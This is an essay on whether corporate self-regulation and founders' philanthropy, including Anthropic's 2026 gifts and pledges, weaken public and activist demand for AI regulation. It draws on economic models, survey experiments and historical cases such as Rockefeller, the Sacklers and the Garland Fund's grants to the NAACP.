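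Some invented numbers show how long this can take. Suppose the company's restraint is worth 10 a year to the regulator, enforcing the same restraint by law would cost 2 of that, and the regulator discounts the future at 5 percent a year. The rate at which the company has to act is the discount rate times the net value of public regulation, divided by the enforcement cost. This gives 0.05 × 8 ÷ 2 = 0.2 a year, or an average wait of five years if the regulator doesn't step in first. If enforcement costs 5, the rate falls to 0.05 and the average wait rises to 20 years. AI is presumably expensive to regulate, since governments have to compete with AI companies for the people who can inspect a model.

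The delay cancels out all the savings expected from self-regulation, so in equilibrium the regulator does no better by waiting than by regulating on the first day. The company gains from the arrangement, and the activists lose.

Without an active regulator, these results reverse. The company restrains itself only to prevent or end a boycott, so the option of self-regulation gives activists a concession they can win. In 1995, for example, Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink an old oil storage platform, the Brent Spar. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by as much as 40 percent, and the company gave in after two months. When a regulator is active, a boycott instead makes public regulation more likely. Years of boycotts over infant formula got no credible voluntary action from Nestlé, but they led governments to intervene.

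In the 2017 published version of their paper, Egorov and Harstad note that the results fit a broad difference between the United States, which has more activism and self-regulation, and Europe, which has more public regulation. For AI, the model implies that voluntary promises are most useful to a company, and most damaging to its critics, where a government is seriously prepared to legislate. It also implies that a company can benefit before it has done anything, because the prospect that it will act gives the state a reason to wait.

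### Experiments with companies that act voluntarily

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether voters, activists and government officials reason like this. The researchers first asked each person about strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging or on the sale of bluefin tuna. Then they described a voluntary measure and asked again. Depending on the version, either all or half of the companies in the industry took part, and they promised either a large change (plastic packaging with at least 70 percent recycled content) or a small one (30 percent).

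The respondents included 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, 1,722 people who had signed a climate change petition, and 923 officials, most of them local. The table, based on the supplement by Malhotra and colleagues, shows the change in support for the strict rule on a scale from 0 to 100. Each range covers the first, second and third issues people considered.

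| Respondents | All companies promise a lot | All promise a little | Half promise a lot | Half promise a little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −2 to −3 | −1 to −3 |
| Petition signers | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 | 0 to +1 |
| Officials | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

These are large effects for a sentence or two of text, and they occurred among committed environmentalists. A sample of 1,708 American adults reacted similarly. In two follow-up experiments in 2018, each with about 2,000 people, the public did not distinguish between generous and modest promises.

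Participation mattered far more than the size of the promise. With another 608 officials, the researchers varied the share of companies that joined. Support for a strict fuel rule fell by 6 points when 95 percent of car companies promised to improve fuel efficiency, and by 15 points when all of them did. The last few companies mattered less for plastic packaging, where the fall grew only from 10 points to 11.

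Malhotra (2019) later used the results to simulate political contests. The side that wanted regulation won 68 percent of the contests if companies did nothing, 16 percent if the whole industry made a modest promise, and 4 percent if the whole industry made a generous one. An industry could therefore get most of the political benefit with a modest promise, as long as every company joined.

The effect is probably smaller outside a survey than in these experiments. Respondents had to assume that the companies would keep their promises, and no campaigner was there to dispute this. Only about 9 percent of the invited officials in the main sample completed the survey. Part of the fall in support is also reasonable, because if wind power companies really cut bird deaths by 60 percent, a ban on turbines near birds would save fewer birds. The surveys also measured support for only one strict rule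 at a time, so a respondent who stopped supporting a ban on plastic packaging could still have wanted a legal minimum for recycled content.

Company announcements of voluntary action can also increase support for legislation. Dana and Nadler (2019) found this effect in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, which reports two studies of support for laws that would require what companies had begun to do voluntarily, although it depended on the respondent's political orientation. They had in mind practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry. They considered that an announcement might make people see the problem as solved, but also that it might alert them to an issue that needed regulating. They suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements to inform the public.

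The two sets of results conflict less than they first seem to, because Malhotra and his co-authors asked about laws that went well beyond the voluntary measure, whereas Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make the voluntary practice compulsory. A company that adopts a practice may make it look normal and affordable, which helps a law requiring the same thing, but may also make stricter laws look unnecessary. No single study has shown this. If it is true, AI companies that publish their safety tests would strengthen the demand for a disclosure law and weaken the demand for limits on development.

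Lyon's two historical cases in *Regulation* fit the difference between a whole industry and a single company. After a leak from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, American chemical makers found that the public trusted them about as little as it trusted tobacco companies. Their trade association set up Responsible Care, a safety programme that every member had to join, partly to prevent government intervention. One of the association's presidents called the programme "the industry's franchise to operate".

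DuPont's voluntary promise to stop making CFCs, the gases used in refrigerators and aerosols, was followed by a stricter rule. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, called for a 50 percent cut in CFC production. The following year, after new evidence of ozone damage, DuPont promised on its own to stop production altogether. Regulators took this as a sign that a full phase-out was affordable, and in 1990 the treaty's members agreed to one. DuPont gained the most from the change because it was ahead of its rivals in making substitutes.

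An AI company that tests its own models could send the same kind of signal by showing that testing is practical and doesn't ruin the business. But when a founder gives to charity, for example by paying for malaria nets, regulators learn nothing about what it would cost to comply with a licensing law.

### Personal effort and easy fixes

Other experiments test how people respond when they feel that they are already contributing. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, surveyed more than 14,000 people in Japan, where households had saved electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Werfel asked a randomly chosen group to report their own energy-saving actions. They were less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among people who had done more. Since the questions gave no new information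 about the climate, being reminded of their own efforts was enough to make a tax seem less pressing.

Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes an experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Some first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste for the climate. This lowered their support for climate policy in agriculture, but was less likely to lower their support for biodiversity policy. The effect stayed mostly within the same subject, which suggests that a gift to an unrelated cause, such as a homeless shelter, probably has little effect on what people want done about AI.

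*Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, is the closest of these studies to a debate about a small gift and a big law. A nudge is a mild push that leaves people free to choose, such as signing households up for renewable electricity unless they opt out. In six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, support for a carbon tax fell when such a nudge was also on offer. The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem at almost no cost. The effect disappeared when they told participants how little the nudge would achieve and played down the economic cost of the tax.

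That result is encouraging for critics of AI philanthropy because it suggests a remedy as well as a danger. If a company announces a fund for displaced workers, a journalist who compares the fund with the likely losses may undo much of its effect on public opinion. The company can also help by presenting the fund as a step towards a larger goal, as Raimi (2021) advises campaigners to do with individual actions in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*. The effect is not universal. climatechange.ie's *Why environmentally friendly behavior can reduce support for environmentally friendly policy* notes that individual action has in some cases increased support for government policy.

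### Claude Corps and the fund for displaced workers

All of these experiments concern conduct, such as a company polluting less or a household using less power. Two large gifts that Anthropic made in June 2026 show how loosely the results apply to donations.

Claude Corps is a $150 million programme to help nonprofits use AI. It will employ 1,000 fellows for a year, and at least 400 host organisations will each get $10,000 and free use of Claude, according to *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026). CodePath, a nonprofit that helps low-income students into technology jobs, manages the programme. A separate $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs will go towards an economic framework for displaced workers, starting with research into the problem.

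Claude Corps doesn't reduce the risks that AI laws usually address. It may help nonprofits, and it certainly introduces them to Anthropic's product, but it doesn't test models or compensate people harmed by them. In the preemption model, it is comparable to the food bank. If it replaces anything public, it is more likely to replace a spending programme than a law. CodePath's chief executive, Michael Ellison, said he had long thought about redesigning AmeriCorps, the federal volunteer service, to take account of AI. The Trump administration had cut AmeriCorps heavily the year before. A voter who sees Claude Corps might worry a little less about those cuts, which is roughly what Buffett had in mind, but has no obvious reason to stop wanting AI companies to face liability.

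The $200 million is more likely to reduce demand for law, because it addresses a harm that people also want governments to address. A voter who sees it might feel less need for a tax on AI companies to support displaced workers. The sum is only a little over a dollar for each person in the American labour force, but the experiments suggest that its size matters little, since the public barely distinguished between generous and modest promises. It matters more that Anthropic acted alone. A joint fund backed by every leading AI company would be closer to the scenarios that moved opinion most, even if it paid each worker very little.

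The research that the $200 million pays for could also increase demand for law. If economists find that AI is eliminating jobs faster than people thought, the problem will look bigger. Daniela Amodei told Gamboa that nobody can understand the disruption without studying it, publishing the results and talking about them.

Bella DeVaan, who directs the Charity Reform Initiative at the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, doubts that any AI company will willingly set aside enough of its profits for everyone AI affects. "The fox can't guard the henhouse," she said. She argues that the public has to decide what the companies owe. She wants stricter regulation, and she wants governments to do their own research on AI's benefits and harms.

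She is right that a company can't bind itself as a law would. Anthropic plans to review Claude Corps after its first year and can end it then. But she is addressing whether donations are enough, and displacement depends on whether the public *thinks* they are. Her comments are a small piece of evidence against displacement. The gifts gave reporters a reason to call her, she used the occasion to ask for tougher laws, and Gamboa's Associated Press report carried her demand alongside the announcement. Dana and Nadler raised this possibility that voluntary action draws attention to a problem.

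The week before, Anthropic had also warned that companies should agree on a way to pause development if humans risk losing control of AI. Anyone following the news therefore heard about the gifts and the warning within days of each other. Even if public opinion had changed that month, it would be hard to know which of the two had caused the change.

The closest AI parallel to the experiments on companies is the joint set of voluntary commitments that seven leading AI companies made at the White House in July 2023, which included testing their models before release. Like the strongest treatments in those experiments, the commitments covered most of the leading developers and the same harms that a law would cover. Safety promises like these can probably do more to satisfy the public than anything the companies' founders give to charity.

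### What polls show about AI regulation

American support for AI regulation was neither low nor falling in polls from 2023 to 2025. It should have been one or the other if AI companies' good works had satisfied the public. In July 2023, YouGov polled voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter rules. About 82 percent did not trust technology executives to regulate AI themselves, and 72 percent wanted development to slow down.

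In August 2023, the Pew Research Center found that 67 percent of Americans who had heard of chatbots such as ChatGPT worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating chatbots than that it would go too far. A year later, Pew asked all adults about regulating AI in general, and 58 percent worried more that the government would not go far enough, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. The lower figure is not evidence that demand weakened, because the second survey asked a different question of a broader group.

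Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, found even broader support in spring 2025. They asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as fast as possible. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed.

In one survey series, trust in businesses' use of AI has grown, as critics of philanthropy would expect. Gallup and Bentley University found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025. Greater trust ought to make voluntary measures more convincing. But philanthropy may not explain the rise, because the question covers all businesses that use AI, many of which give nothing to AI causes, and people may have grown used to the technology.

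These polls rule out the strongest version of the displacement claim, that donations have already persuaded most Americans that AI needs no rules. They can't rule out a smaller effect, because support might have been 85 percent instead of 80 without any voluntary measures or gifts. The polls also predate the Anthropic founders' pledge and Claude Corps, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a test. Even if support later fell, there would be many possible causes, such as a run of useful products or a change of president. An experiment could isolate a pledge's effect by telling only some participants about it.

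Telling a pollster that you support a law also takes little effort. In the preemption model, citizens act only when a law is worth more to them than the trouble of organising for it. Most polls measure roughly whether people would like a law, and almost nobody who tells Gallup they want AI rules will ever write to a legislator about them. The people who organise are a small group, often employed by nonprofits, and a donor could win them over or wear them down without changing the national poll results.

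## Whether giving improves the donor's reputation and eases the donor's conscience

Paying for malaria nets does not reduce the risks of AI, so a founder's gift of nets can weaken public support for AI laws only by improving people's opinion of the founder. Giving can also ease the founder's conscience, which may change how the founder behaves even if the public never learns of the gift. The evidence for these two effects comes from different kinds of research.

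A donor's reputation can weaken regulation only if the gift improves the donor's image, people who think better of the donor ask for lower taxes or looser rules, and politicians respond to those demands. Most research on this concerns taxes on the rich, so it is only a rough guide to rules for AI companies.

### Charity and how deserved a fortune seems

*Do rich people “deserve” to be rich?* (Black and Davidai, 2020) reports nine studies, with 1,707 people, on how rich people's spending affects beliefs about how they got rich. People were more likely to credit a fortune to hard work and competence if its owner gave generously to charity instead of buying luxuries. Davidai told Columbia Business School, where he worked, that present spending doesn't indicate how somebody got rich, but that people treat it as if it does.

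The studies were small, averaging about 190 participants each. They also compared charity with luxuries, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from admiring charity and how much from disliking private jets. Still, the result supports the critics' claim about the donor's image, and the effect doesn't require the donor to say anything about the business.

Davidai goes further, arguing that if people thought the very rich were undeserving, "they might strive to change the system", so public acts of charity help preserve it. This is close to Buffett's view but adds a psychological explanation. However, believing that somebody earned their money is different from having a view about what the government should do.

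### From a better image to lower taxes

Hansen (2022), in *Greed, Envy, and Admiration*, tested the connection by giving 1,420 Americans a story about a small village. In about half of the versions, a man called Thomas was one of the richest villagers. Some people read that he was happy to share his money with other villagers, and some read that he preferred to keep it all. Opposition to taxing people like Thomas was 14 points higher, on a 100-point scale, when he was happy to share than when he preferred to keep his money. It was only 7 points higher when he had become rich by working hard than when he had been lucky.

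These are substantial effects, but the village scenario favours them. Thomas shares with the same people a tax would help, so his generosity reduces the need for the tax. Every reader also learned whether he was generous, so the 14 points may partly reflect a wish to punish a miser. Hansen found a similar pattern in national surveys in Denmark and the United States, where people who considered the rich generous were more opposed to taxing them, though such surveys can't show which opinion came first.

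The effect was smaller when real money was at stake. *Trickle-Down Economics, Merit, and Redistribution* (Brunetti, Grimalda and Marino, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,346 Americans from the poorest and richest fifths of the population. Each decided how much of $50 to move from an entrepreneur who earned more than $100,000 a year to a person who earned less than $10,000. The researchers carried out one of the decisions, chosen at random, with real people who matched the descriptions. On average, participants moved about half of the money. They moved 1.3 percentage points less from entrepreneurs who had given more than $3,600 to charity in the past year than from those who had given less than $20.

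All of that leniency came from the poorer participants, who took about 3 points less from donors, or roughly $1.50 out of the $50. The richer participants ignored the donations. Buffett would expect this pattern, since charity made the people with the most to gain from redistribution slightly more lenient.

In a later wave of the study, only 6 percent of the poorer participants said that rich people give out of altruism, and 54 percent said they give for tax purposes. Brunetti and colleagues found that the leniency was greater among people who thought donations were important for the economy, and found no sign that it depended on whether people thought the rich were selfish. If that is right, a donor can benefit from giving without looking sincere.

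Other behaviour may matter as much as charity. Kris-Stella Trump (2025), in *When Is It Fair to Tax the Rich?*, found in experiments in the United States and Denmark that support for taxing rich people fell for those who treated their workers well or avoided using tax loopholes. Hard work had little or no effect. An AI founder who treats staff and the public fairly might therefore gain some of the protection that charity offers without donating.

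### An experiment on billionaires' public image

The largest of these experiments gives critics less support. *Billionaire Superstar* (Perez-Truglia and Yusof, 2024) surveyed each of 9,013 Americans about one of five billionaires: Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg or Michael Bloomberg. Some participants received information about him, such as a picture of Gates's $130 million mansion, and others received none. It then asked what top income tax rate they would set for people earning more than $10 million a year. Participants who received no information chose 42.5 percent on average, compared with an actual top rate of 37 percent.

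| What participants learned | Change in preferred top tax rate | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| The billionaire has a lavish home | +2.0 points | Feelings about him did not change |
| Something besides honest hard work helped to make him rich | No clear change (−0.1) | People respected him less and thought he deserved his wealth less |
| How much he earns | +1.9 points | The effect on the tax rate was gone a month later |
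| The richest Americans pay a lower tax rate than a typical American | −3.9 points | More people thought billionaires' taxes were unfairly low |

All four kinds of information changed the beliefs they were meant to change, but only information about the lavish home robustly increased support for taxation. A panel of 81 experts had predicted that all four would raise the preferred tax rate by roughly 5 to 10 points.

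Two of the results don't fit the theory of reputation laundering well. Participants who learned that luck or misconduct had helped a billionaire thought less of him but did not want to tax him more. Those who saw his mansion wanted to tax him more but did not think less of him. So people's opinion of a billionaire can change without affecting how much they want to tax him, and a gift that improves a donor's reputation doesn't necessarily reduce demand for taxes or regulation.

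None of the participants learned about philanthropy, so the experiment cannot show what effect a gift has. People may care more about how the rich use their money than about how they got it. That would explain why the mansion had an effect and the story of luck did not, and it would also fit Thomas's village. In that case, charity could lower demand for taxes, probably by a few points.

Perez-Truglia and Yusof think support fell among people who learned how low tax rates were because people are reluctant to ask for a rate far above the current one. Nobody has shown that people think about AI rules in the same way, but if they do, a campaign that stresses how few rules AI companies face could make strict rules seem like too big a jump.

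A shift of a few points in public opinion may not change policy either. The average participant already wanted a top tax rate somewhat above the actual one, and 78.5 percent of those who received no information supported a minimum income tax for billionaires, which Congress has never passed. If politicians ignore a majority that large, something other than public opinion is preventing the tax.

Gifts should also affect demand for taxes more than demand for safety rules, because taxes raise money for public purposes and donors can say they have already given some. If AI founders' giving weakens demand for any law, it is most likely to be a tax on AI fortunes.

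### Rockefeller and the Walsh Commission

John D. Rockefeller's career tests all three steps at once. He was the richest American of his time and, along with Andrew Carnegie, the most famous giver. By 1910 he had put tens of millions of dollars into the University of Chicago, medical research and schools in the South. Few of his critics treated him more leniently because of it. In 1905 a group of Congregational ministers protested that his $100,000 gift to their church's foreign missions was "tainted money", although it turned out that the missions board had asked him for it. The federal government sued to break up his company, Standard Oil, in 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered the breakup in May 1911.

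Two weeks later the Court ruled against American Tobacco under the same law. The company's head, James B. Duke, had given much less than Rockefeller and did not create his large charitable endowment until 1924. Two cases are weak evidence, but they don't support Giridharadas's claim that good works kept regulators away from Zuckerberg.

In March 1910, while the lawsuit was under way, a senator introduced a bill to give the planned Rockefeller Foundation a federal charter. George Wickersham, the attorney general, objected, asking whether Congress should help Rockefeller perpetuate his wealth in his own name just as the government was trying to destroy the business combination that had produced it. Rockefeller's advisers offered concessions, including capping the foundation's size at $100 million and letting senior public officials reject its trustees. The House of Representatives passed a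 revised bill in 1913, but the Senate did not. Rockefeller got his charter from New York State that May, without those restrictions.

Less than a year later, the foundation was caught up in a miners' strike at Colorado Fuel and Iron, whose largest shareholder was the Rockefeller family. On 20 April 1914 state militia and company guards attacked the strikers' tent colony at Ludlow. About 20 people died, including two women and eleven children who had hidden in a pit beneath a tent that burned. Later that year the foundation hired Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labour minister, to study relations between employers and workers.

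Congress had already set up a Commission on Industrial Relations, chaired by the lawyer Frank Walsh. Walsh suspected that King's research used charitable money to defend the company, and he called Rockefeller and his son to testify in 1915. The commission's staff concluded that the men who controlled industry were extending their control to education and social services. The staff wanted Congress to require federal charters for large foundations, limit their size, inspect their finances and make them report publicly.

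Rockefeller's giving drew scrutiny, and the foundation gave his opponents something else to investigate. But Congress adopted none of the staff's proposals for foundations, and strict federal rules on their payouts came only with the Tax Reform Act of 1969.

King's work had a more lasting effect at the mines. In 1915 he helped Rockefeller's son introduce a plan that let miners elect representatives and raise grievances but did not recognise their union. Other companies copied it. Economists expect voluntary measures of this kind to preempt law, and the plan lasted about twenty years, until Congress banned employer-controlled unions in 1935. It probably did more than any of Rockefeller's gifts to reduce the pressure for labour law, because it dealt with what the miners were angry about.

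Rockefeller's reputation eventually recovered, and many people now think of him first as a philanthropist. The recovery came too late to prevent the breakup of Standard Oil.

### The Sacklers

The Sackler family is a better example of donors whose giving protected their reputation. Some of its members owned Purdue Pharma, which began selling the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996. The family name was on galleries and buildings at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, the Louvre and several universities, but not on the drug. In 2007 Purdue's parent company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about how addictive OxyContin was. Museums kept taking the family's money for another decade, and the Victoria and Albert Museum in London opened a Sackler Courtyard in 2017.

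That year, long magazine articles connected the galleries to the drug. In March 2018 the photographer Nan Goldin, who had been addicted to OxyContin, led a protest inside the Metropolitan's Sackler Wing. In 2019 the Tate and the Guggenheim said they would take no more gifts from the family, and the Louvre removed the family's name. The Metropolitan removed it in 2021. The gifts had given protesters a famous venue and a demand that museums could meet quickly.

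It is much less clear that the gifts protected Purdue from the law. The company also had salespeople, lobbyists and doctors it paid, whose work bore more directly on opioids than donations to museums did. Some of the largest gifts were made before OxyContin existed, so the donors cannot have intended them to protect it, even if they later helped.

The Sacklers' good name also depended on the public not knowing where their money came from. AI founders don't have that advantage, because anyone who hears that Dario Amodei is giving away a fortune is likely to hear at the same time that he made it from AI.

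### Moral licensing

Buffett's claim about conscience is harder to test, because few billionaires take part in experiments. The closest research is on moral licensing, in which people do something good and then allow themselves worse conduct. In an early experiment, published in 2001, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller gave some participants a chance to disagree with crudely sexist statements. Those participants were then more willing than the others to say that a stereotypically male job would suit a man better than a woman. Having shown that they weren't prejudiced, they seemed to worry less about looking prejudiced.

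Many similar studies followed. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg combined 91 of them in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (2015) and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small. The true effect may be even smaller, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Small studies need a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if studies without significant results go unpublished, published small studies will tend to show larger effects than published large ones.

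Kuper and Bott found publication bias in the research on moral licensing in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* (2019). One method of correcting for it reduced the average effect to 0.18 standard deviations, and another reduced it to about zero. A later meta-analysis by Amanda Rotella and colleagues found that the effect was several times larger when other people were watching. This suggests that much of what looks like an eased conscience comes from reputation, because people who have been seen to do good expect others to forgive them more.

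The study closest to corporate philanthropy is a field experiment by John List and Fatemeh Momeni, *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2017). They hired more than 3,000 people for a short job and told some of them that the employer gave to charity. Hearing this led 20 percent more workers to cheat on their main task. The workers seem to have treated the employer's good deed as partly their own.

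For AI companies, this matters more for the staff than for the founders. Many Anthropic employees have pledged shares, and AI researchers could put pressure on their employers by resigning, speaking to reporters or refusing to work on a project. If pledging makes them feel they have done their part, a company may face less of this pressure. However, cheating on a brief online job is very different from keeping quiet about a danger at work. Giving can also have the opposite effect, because people often try to act consistently with their past actions. An employee who pledges most of their shares to AI safety groups may become more attached to the cause, and will have less to lose if the share price falls.

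### Amodei's case for giving

*The Adolescence of Technology*, the January 2026 essay in which Amodei set out the founders' pledge, is the best account of why an AI founder gives. He regrets that many rich people in technology have come to see philanthropy as fraudulent or useless, and points to the lives saved by the Gates Foundation and by PEPFAR, the US government's programme against HIV. He also holds up Rockefeller and Carnegie as industrialists who felt that they owed something to society. That choice would have surprised Wickersham and Walsh, which is some evidence that a century of giving can improve a donor's reputation.

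In the essay, Amodei argues that private action can't handle a problem this large and that governments will have to step in with progressive taxes, which might fall on AI companies in particular. He therefore doesn't offer charity as an alternative to law. He also tells other billionaires that if they don't support a good version of such a tax, they will get a bad one designed by a mob.

A follower of Buffett could read that warning as an admission that the rich should give up something now to avoid losing more later, and may well be right. But the concession Amodei recommends is a tax, which he could not revoke, and someone hoping to replace taxes with charity would be unlikely to ask for both in the same essay. He may still have an interest in how the tax is designed. The effect on the public also depends on which part of the message people heard, and a promise to give away 80 percent of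 a fortune is more newsworthy than an argument about tax design.

### The reception of the October 2026 pledges

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026, a month before it priced its shares, and reporters quickly connected the announcement to public anger about AI. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) did so in its headline. It also reported Elon Musk's promise that in 2027 he would give every child in America a share of SpaceX, which owns his AI business. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, noted that the company was preparing for a record listing while public reaction to AI was growing more negative, and presented the fund as the latest of several defensive moves by leading AI companies.

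This coverage should have limited any gain in reputation, because readers learned about the gift and a reason to distrust it at the same time. But it may not have removed the gain. Participants in the $50 experiment went easier on donors even though poorer Americans in the same study mostly thought that the rich give to save tax. Musk's promise could also weaken demand for regulation without improving anyone's opinion of him, because it would give millions of families a small stake in the share price of a company that builds AI, and so a small reason to dislike laws that might lower that price.

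The timing makes a defensive motive plausible but doesn't prove one. A company about to sell shares to the public has to tell buyers about a plan to give away 5 percent of its stock, whatever the public mood. The founders' personal pledge was also at least nine months old by then.

Better evidence of motive would come from private messages about the announcement, gifts the donors never publicised, or a comparison of what a company's executives say about regulation with what its lobbyists ask for. None of this would show whether the pledges changed what anybody wanted from the government. An email in which an executive hoped the fund would calm the public would be evidence only that the company had tried to do so. Even if the founders were entirely sincere, a voter who admired them for it might still decide that a tax on AI fortunes was no longer needed.

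## How dependence on donors changes what nonprofits ask for

A nonprofit that campaigns for AI laws has to pay its staff, usually with money from a few donors. A donor who wanted weaker laws could order a grantee to stop asking for strong ones, but money can change a movement's demands without an order, in three ways:

- *Selection.* Donors fund groups that already agree with them.
- *Self-censorship.* A group drops or softens a demand because it fears losing a grant or hopes to win one.
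- *Outgrowing.* Moderate groups with funding hire more people and get more attention than radical groups without it, until the moderates speak for the whole movement.

Sociologists call the combined result channelling, in which donors shift a movement towards moderate groups, aims and tactics by choosing whom to fund. Selection, outgrowing and self-censorship all leave the moderates with most of the money, so outsiders find it hard to tell which has happened. The difference matters for displacement because self-censorship removes a demand that somebody was making, whereas selection and outgrowing may leave the radicals as loud as before and add moderates, which would increase the total demand for law.

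### Foundation money in the civil rights movement

The classic study is Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert's *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), summarised in *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of University of Wisconsin lecture slides. Jenkins and Eckert compared newspaper records of Black protest in the United States with records of grants to find out whether outside money had started the movement or made it more moderate. Protests grew first and the grants followed, so the money had not started the movement. It went mainly to moderate organisations, especially after the mid-1960s, and declined after 1973, when there was less disruption. They concluded that the funding had steered organisations in a more moderate direction.

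Their evidence for taming is mixed. Some funders knowingly gave to militant groups, apparently to support them, and the grants did not seem to distract the movement from its more militant "Black Power" agenda. The Ford Foundation fits the theory better. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, a Ford programme officer described a preference for "rational" and "constructive" programmes over "the man in the street". Ford funded dozens of civil rights groups in the late 1960s but gave by far the largest grants to two of them.

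Herbert Haines studied how radical civil rights groups affected the income of moderate ones. He collected figures on the outside funding of seven organisations from 1952 to 1970 and ranked them from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income grew sharply in the 1960s. SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, the two most radical groups, lost income after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had made white donors more willing to fund moderates, which he called a positive radical flank effect.

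His data are weak. Morgan (*An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, 1990) points out that 46 percent of the income figures are estimated or missing. The Black Panthers and the Black Muslims are important to the original argument but are not among the seven organisations. Donors may also have given more because the moderates were winning. But Chenoweth and Schock (2017) describe a related pattern in the Texas women's movement, where moderates won over political elites by publicly distancing themselves from radicals.

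If Haines is right, moderates benefit from radicals whom the moderates' donors refuse to fund. Campaigners who want to halt AI development could lead donors to give more to groups that ask only for mandatory testing, while struggling to pay their own staff. If the radicals closed for lack of money, donors might lose interest in the moderates too, as the fall in funding after 1973 suggests.

The civil rights movement, though steered by donors, also won binding laws. Haines notes that Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and that both met long-standing demands of the moderates. No one knows whether more money for the radicals would have produced stronger laws or a backlash.

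### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

The best-documented case of a donor changing a group's demands, though heavily disputed, is that of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). The NAACP focused mainly on lynching and mob violence in its early decades and later became famous for its lawsuits against segregated schools. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Megan Ming Francis attributes this change to the NAACP's biggest funder and calls the process "movement capture".

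The funder was the American Fund for Public Service, or Garland Fund. Charles Garland, a young man who disapproved of inherited wealth, set it up in 1922 with about a million dollars that he had at first refused. Its directors were radicals who wanted to change the economic system, so rich people's desire to protect their money doesn't explain what followed.

At first the Fund had a strong safeguard for its grantees' independence. Garland told the directors not to use conditions or any other means to control a group's policy, and the directors only responded to applications. In 1922 and 1923 they gave the NAACP about $3,400 for publicity supporting a federal anti-lynching bill, which passed the House of Representatives but died in the Senate.

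In May 1929 the directors dropped this approach. They stopped accepting applications and decided to fund only projects that their own members or committees sponsored. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and was the Fund's only Black director, had given them five recommendations for helping Black Americans, with the fight against lynching first and fairer school funding last. The Fund's 1929 plan proposed to spend about $300,000 on civil rights, but only $10,000 of it on fighting lynching, the smallest item in the budget. In 1930 the directors voted six to five for a version that left out lynching and offered $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway cars, juries and housing.

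Francis uses letters to show that the NAACP went along reluctantly. Morris Ernst, the Garland Fund's treasurer, complained that Walter White of the NAACP was slow to send a draft. White asked Ernst exactly what he wanted, then sent a draft along those lines and remarked that he had "no pride of authorship". The NAACP was poor, and before the Garland Fund no foundation or individual had given it $1,000 or more.

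Francis also read the minutes of 11 NAACP board meetings a year from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often the board discussed racial violence, education, labour and voting. Racial violence was the most discussed every year until 1931, after which discussion of education rose sharply.

John Fabian Witt, who wrote a history of the Fund, gives a different account in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)* (2025). He argues that Black leaders chose the lawsuits as part of a plan to change the economy of the South. The plan was that education and legal protection from violence would make it easier for Black workers to organise, and that the lawsuits would bring tax money into Black communities. Adams (2025), in *The Radical Fund Behind Brown*, quotes a passage from Witt's book in which Johnson and White argue to the Fund that Black workers did not yet dare to organise, and that money alone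 could not change this but a campaign run by the NAACP might.

Francis answers that historians too readily treat a funder's files as a record of what Black leaders wanted. White and Johnson were writing to people whose money they needed. ZNetwork's *A review of The Radical Fund* also criticises Witt for playing down the directors' considerable power over the groups they funded.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Johnson and White could have sincerely preferred the lawsuits to anything else the Fund was likely to pay for, and still have preferred a campaign against lynching if they had been free to choose. The board minutes can't show whether they did, because a grant for school lawsuits gives a board more school business to discuss even if nobody's priorities have changed. Recorded lynchings had also fallen from more than 50 in 1922 to about 10 in 1929. The last step, from several issues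 to schools alone, resulted largely from the Depression and a decision by the NAACP's own lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston. The Fund's investments lost so much value that it could offer only $10,000, with perhaps $10,000 more later, and Houston decided that this was too little to pursue two issues.

Either way, the grant strengthened the demand for binding law against school segregation, while the demand for a law against lynching weakened. The lawsuits led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. The NAACP kept lobbying Congress for an anti-lynching law, but Francis says most of its resources were committed to the school cases. Congress did not make lynching a federal hate crime until 2022.

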